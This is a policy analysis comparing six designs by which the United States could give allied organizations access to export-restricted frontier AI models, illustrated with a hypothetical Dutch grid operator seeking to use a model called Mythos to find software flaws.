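The United States could give allies standing access to restricted models in at least six ways. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet organizations one at a time. Governments, companies and analysts have proposed four other designs. A sixth, a community of authorized users like the one under AUKUS, still seems to be only a theoretical possibility for AI models.

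| Design | Rule | Who decides | Monitoring | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country whitelist | Any customer in a listed country may buy | Washington | The provider's ordinary checks | Washington removes the country |
| Authorized users | Listed organizations in qualifying countries may use the model and share work | The ally's government, then Washington | Audits by both governments | Either government removes the user |
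| Vetted organizations | Anyone with an approved purpose and good enough security may apply | The developer, Washington or both | Request logs | The provider closes the account |
| Guarded facility | Approved people use the model inside a secure site | Both governments | Guards, inspections and control of the keys | The supplier withholds keys or new versions |
| Mutual recognition | Members accept each other's reviews | The member that does the review | Checks on the reviewers | Members withdraw approval or recognition |
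| Joint development | Allies use a model they helped pay for | A shared board | Joint management | The founding agreement sets the terms |

Suppose a Dutch grid operator wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in the software that balances its network. Its security team includes a Canadian and a native of Iran who later gained Dutch citizenship and kept Iranian citizenship. A contractor in Malaysia maintains some of the code. In December 2026 the operator could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, but it would not know how long an answer would take or how much influence the US government had over the decision. The waiting times below are guesses except where they follow a precedent.

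### A country whitelist

Under a whitelist, an organization in a listed country could buy the restricted model much as it buys the public one. Britain reportedly lobbied for such a list, and the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* asked for "an explicit allied carve-out."

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) proposes that Washington recognize Australia as "a trusted destination exempt from export controls on frontier AI models." Merchant argues that the trust behind the AUKUS exemption should extend to models.

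The Commerce Department lifted its license requirement on June 30, so the exemption would matter only if Washington imposed another. The exemption also would not oblige Anthropic to sell to Australians, so Merchant wants separate agreements with the developers.

The Dutch operator would probably do well under a whitelist. The AI diffusion rule favored the Netherlands, and Winter-Levy expected supporters of tight control to include the country in a small group with the Five Eyes, Japan and South Korea. The operator could have Mythos within days of signing a contract, and its Canadian engineer could use the model. The Iranian-born engineer would count as Dutch if the list followed the EAR, but as both Dutch and Iranian under the ITAR.

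Malaysia would probably not be on the list, so the contractor could not use the model. If the operator shared its login anyway and the contractor leaked it, Anthropic could close the account and Washington could blacklist the operator. But Washington could pressure the Dutch government only by threatening to remove the Netherlands from the list, which would punish every Dutch hospital for one company's mistake. That threat would be hard to believe, so the Dutch government would have little reason to police its companies.

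### A community of authorized users

This design would list organizations as well as countries. Each ally's government would vet its own organizations, the US government would check them again, and those on the list could use the model and share work without further permission. Merchant borrows the AUKUS test of comparable export controls but applies it to a whole country. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* calls AUKUS cooperation "an excellent basis" for sharing AI but does not suggest a list of users.

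Companies value being on the AUKUS list partly because it makes them easier to work with. The technology company Antillion expects larger contractors to find its products easier to build into their own, according to Defense Advancement's *Antillion joins AUKUS Authorised User Community*. A small security company on a similar list for AI could use Mythos on a power company's systems without seeking approval for each job.

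The Dutch operator would have to wait for its government to qualify. Britain and Australia qualified about eight months after Congress set the tests, and Canada took two years to recover its arms exemption. Vetting the operator might take a few more months. The operator could then share its results with any listed German or Canadian power company that ran the same software.

The Canadian engineer should have no trouble. The Iranian-born engineer could face the kind of dispute that took Canada a decade to settle. The Malaysian contractor could not join, so a listed company would have to take over any work that involved the model. If the contractor obtained and leaked a login, either government acting alone could remove the operator, and Dutch prosecutors would have a law written for such cases.

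### Vetting organizations and uses

Only this design has been used with frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI built it, but they no longer decide alone who gets access. The United States Studies Centre suggests a version limited to security agencies and organizations with a defensive purpose.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* supports a federal testing framework, arguing that it would help get advanced tools to "critical infrastructure defenders, allies, and other trusted partners." The company has a commercial interest in that outcome, and a testing framework would not require Washington to approve foreign customers.

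Anthropic included power companies in Project Glasswing, so the Dutch operator has the right purpose, but its size could count against it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organizations it added, an attack could affect more than 100 million people, and the Netherlands has only about 18 million. The operator could reply that a failure might spread through the connected European grid. It might have to wait two or three months for access, judging by Glasswing's first expansion and how long the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for Mythos 5.

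Both engineers would probably qualify through their employer. Mayer Brown reports that the June 26 letter exempted the trusted partners' foreign employees from the license requirement. Those partners were American, but Washington could offer a Dutch partner the same exemption.

The Malaysian contractor could apply for its own account, which would be safer than using the operator's login. If the contractor leaked, Anthropic could close that account and check the logs to see what the contractor had asked, while leaving the operator connected. The operator's main problem is that nobody has to answer it, and it cannot appeal if Anthropic or Washington refuses.

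### Guarded facilities

Merchant wants Australian agencies to get new American models without delay and run them on classified systems. Australia is already paying A$2 billion for a Top Secret cloud, which Amazon's cloud division will operate and should open in 2027. Australia's signals intelligence agency has also negotiated access to Mythos to check for flaws, according to The Strategist. That shows a government can get access to a restricted model, though there is no public sign that the agency holds the model's weights.

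Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset," so the agreement would have to promise new versions as well.

The supplier might also want an off switch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party kept sending them signed approvals. The design was meant to make smuggled chips useless, but it could also let the supplier stop a model running in an ally's building. An ally that wanted its own copy to escape American control would have little reason to accept those chips.

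The Dutch operator would have to bring its software to the facility and wait behind the defense ministry and the intelligence services. If the Netherlands had to build the facility first, the wait could easily exceed a year. Both engineers would need security clearances, and the Iranian-born engineer might not get one.

The contractor would receive only a description of each flaw in the code it maintains, so it could leak the flaws but not the model. No other design would reduce contractor risk further. But if a spy copied the weights from the facility, neither government could get them back.

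### Mutual recognition

Countries that practice mutual recognition accept each other's tests instead of repeating them. For AI, they could recognize reviews of a model's safety or reviews of a user's security. The proposals often fail to distinguish the two, and only recognizing security reviews would help the Dutch operator much.

Rasser proposes that a new American agency test each frontier model before release and that allies accept its findings. Common test standards would come next, and shared export controls much later. Rasser expects allies to join because they already depend on American models and mostly lack the access, computing power and cleared staff to test them fully. The plan would save developers from repeating tests in every country, but if a Dutch regulator accepted an American test of Mythos, the developer would still not have to offer the model to Dutch companies.

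The German Marshall Fund goes further, calling for a coalition with "common access standards, safety requirements, and coordinated controls." It suggests starting with a transatlantic working group, which could build on a cybersecurity recognition agreement that the EU and the United States have committed to pursue.

AI executives have also asked for a coalition. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites a CNBC source as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told leaders at the G7 summit in June that cooperation should include structured access to frontier models and exclude China. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that countries and businesses were "coalescing" around a forum for standards. OpenAI proposed the forum, and almost nobody else who attended the lunch spoke publicly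 about it.

In the *Financial Times*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules," according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The article notes that outsiders have little way to check what happens inside a data center.

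Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points to two financial bodies with stronger enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, blacklists countries that break them. The Basel Committee writes standards for bank capital, and national regulators enforce them. An AI coalition could likewise cut off members that ignored its rules, but allies would want to know whether the United States could also be found to have broken them.

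If coalition members recognized each other's reviews of users, the Dutch cybersecurity agency could inspect the operator and the US government would accept the result, perhaps within weeks. The same inspection could cover both engineers and the Malaysian contractor. Rasser proposes building on an existing network of ten governments that test AI and adding the Netherlands to it.

If the contractor leaked, the Dutch agency would withdraw its approval and explain itself to the other members. If the agency failed repeatedly, they could stop recognizing it, which would penalize the people who made the mistakes. But like CoCom, the coalition would be only as safe as its weakest member, and some members might approve users too easily to help their own companies.

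### Joint development

Allies could also help build a frontier model and own part of it. Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership," in which the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia and ASML would pool money, chips and talent. The proposal is based on the F-35 program, which has levels of partnership. The partners would start with a pilot project and invest more if it worked.

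Belfield's 2024 rankings, which are one researcher's judgment, compare this partnership with a private American project and a US government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second on security, behind the government project, and last on feasibility. Belfield expected a training run on the scale possible by 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so even several governments together might struggle to pay for it.

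An AI agreement would also have to define ownership by specifying whether each owner got the weights, guaranteed hosted use or only a vote. Britain paid more than any other foreign partner for the F-35 and still did not get its source code. Belfield describes one way to give owners real control over the next model, which is to use chips that will not start a training run until every partner approves it.

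The Netherlands would be a natural partner because it is home to ASML and joined the F-35 program at the second level. The grid operator would eventually get access through its government's share, but the model would take years to build, and the operator needs to find flaws now. The partners would have to agree on rules for foreign staff and outside contractors. If the Malaysian contractor leaked a login, the board could suspend the operator. A leak by one of the project's own engineers would matter far more, because engineers from every partner country would have learned how to train the next model.

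### Comparing the designs

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on evidence from a similar arrangement, and J marks a judgment.

| Design | Speed | Leak exposure | Predictability for allies | Administrative load | Pressure to build alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country whitelist | Days, once listed (J) | High, with no vetting of each user (J) | High until the list changes (J) | Low (J) | Low if listed, high if not (J) |
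| Authorized users | Months or years to set up (E), then fast (J) | Moderate (J) | High, with published rules (J) | High, including new laws (E) | Low for members (J) |
| Vetted organizations | Weeks to months (E) | Moderate, with one known leak through a contractor (E) | Low so far (E) | High for each user (J) | Moderate (J) |
| Guarded facility | A year or more (J) | Unlikely but permanent (J) | Good until new versions stop (J) | High (J) | Low for governments, high for companies (J) |
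| Mutual recognition | Years to agree, then weeks (J) | Depends on the weakest reviewer (E) | Moderate (J) | Moderate, and shared (J) | Low for members (J) |
| Joint development | Years (E) | High, because methods spread too (J) | High for owners (J) | Very high (E) | Low for owners (J) |

Only the evidence on vetted organizations comes from the AI field. The rest comes from the arms exemptions, CoCom and the F-35 program. Every entry in the last column is a judgment.

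The leak ratings also depend on who joins. A whitelist that admits everyone would let in the careless recipients who add most of the risk.

Vetting suits the Dutch operator best for now. It already exists, and it is the only design that could judge the Malaysian contractor on its own security. Its decisions are hard to predict mostly because it lacks rules, and writing those would be easier than negotiating a new treaty or building a jointly owned data center. Governments could also combine vetting with a whitelist, giving organizations in listed countries a right to a decision by a fixed date.

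### Terms that any design needs

Under any access structure, an ally needs to know how to qualify. RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, because it does not specify what the partner can do with a model. It recommends publishing the basics now, including what triggers a review and what a trusted organization must do, and leaving formal standards for later. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to announce the technical features that concern it. Developers would then at least know which models were likely to need a license.

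Allies also want notice before Washington withdraws access. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar restrictions. Even a day's notice would let the Dutch operator save its results and finish repairing a flaw it had just found.

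An appeal must go to someone who can reverse the decision. The operator could ask Anthropic to reconsider, but Anthropic cannot overrule the Commerce Department. American courts are slow, and it is unclear whether they would hear a foreign customer's case. A small panel of American and allied officials could decide faster, provided Washington agreed beforehand to follow its rulings or explain in writing why it would not.

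Critical services also need continuity. A power company, for example, could be allowed to keep the previous version of a model while officials investigate the new one. Something like this probably happened in June, when the shutdown did not affect Mythos Preview. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. That is a serious commitment, but it would not have kept Fable running on the evening of June 12.

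The promise must also come from someone able to keep it. A paper publicized by the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Merchant wants both kinds of agreement, along with commitments from data center operators on capacity, continuity and price. Merchant also warns against tying access to other disputes. Britain's technology deal with the United States depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which allowed Washington to suspend it.

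Retransfer rules should treat sharing a login differently from reporting a software flaw. The operator should not share its login with the Malaysian contractor, but it has to tell the contractor about a flaw in the contractor's code. The rule could follow Wassenaar's 2017 exemption and let users report a flaw to whoever can fix it. Users would need permission to pass on working attack code, which the contractor rarely needs to fix the flaw.

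Restrictions should also expire as other models catch up. Rosenquist's *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted* suggests an "N-1" approach, which would restrict only the latest models. A fixed period is easy to plan around, but progress may be faster or slower than expected. The diffusion rule used a more flexible test that exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. Under that test, limits on Mythos Preview might have ended in September 2026, when a Chinese open-weight model roughly matched it at building attack tools. The Dutch operator could then have used the American model instead of downloading the Chinese one.

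### What if there is an emergency?

Fixed commitments could prevent Washington from acting quickly in an emergency. If a jailbreak let strangers use a model to attack power grids, a promise of 30 days' notice before withdrawing access would leave the model available to them for that time. No government would sign such a promise, so any workable agreement needs an exception for emergencies. It is difficult to make that exception narrow enough that the commitments still bind Washington in ordinary cases.

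Rasser's answer is to match the remedy to the danger:

| What reviewers find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

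For an acute threat, the proposed agency could begin a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. The order would have limits that the June shutdown lacked. The agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse, and courts could review the decision.

Three days may still be too long to wait if attackers are already using the model. The U.S. government could instead order an immediate pause that would lapse after 72 hours unless reviewers confirmed the danger. Without that confirmation, such a pause in June would have ended on the 15th.

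Reviewers may not be able to reach a sound verdict so quickly, since Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent two weeks on the jailbreak report. Rasser replies that the reviewers would be checking a single claim against tests they had already run. But the American testing center that would do the work has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year.

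Washington could also limit a pause to the users it is worried about. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying the rule on military intelligence users to every foreigner, as the June letter did. A list of vetted users would let the Commerce Department leave the Dutch operator connected, unless attackers had taken over a vetted account or the model was acting dangerously.

Merchant argues that public agreements and American data centers on allied soil would make it politically harder for Washington to cut off allies' access. They would not rule out a cutoff. Washington narrowed Canada's exemption from arms-export licensing in 1999, which showed that an ally's privileged access can be reduced.
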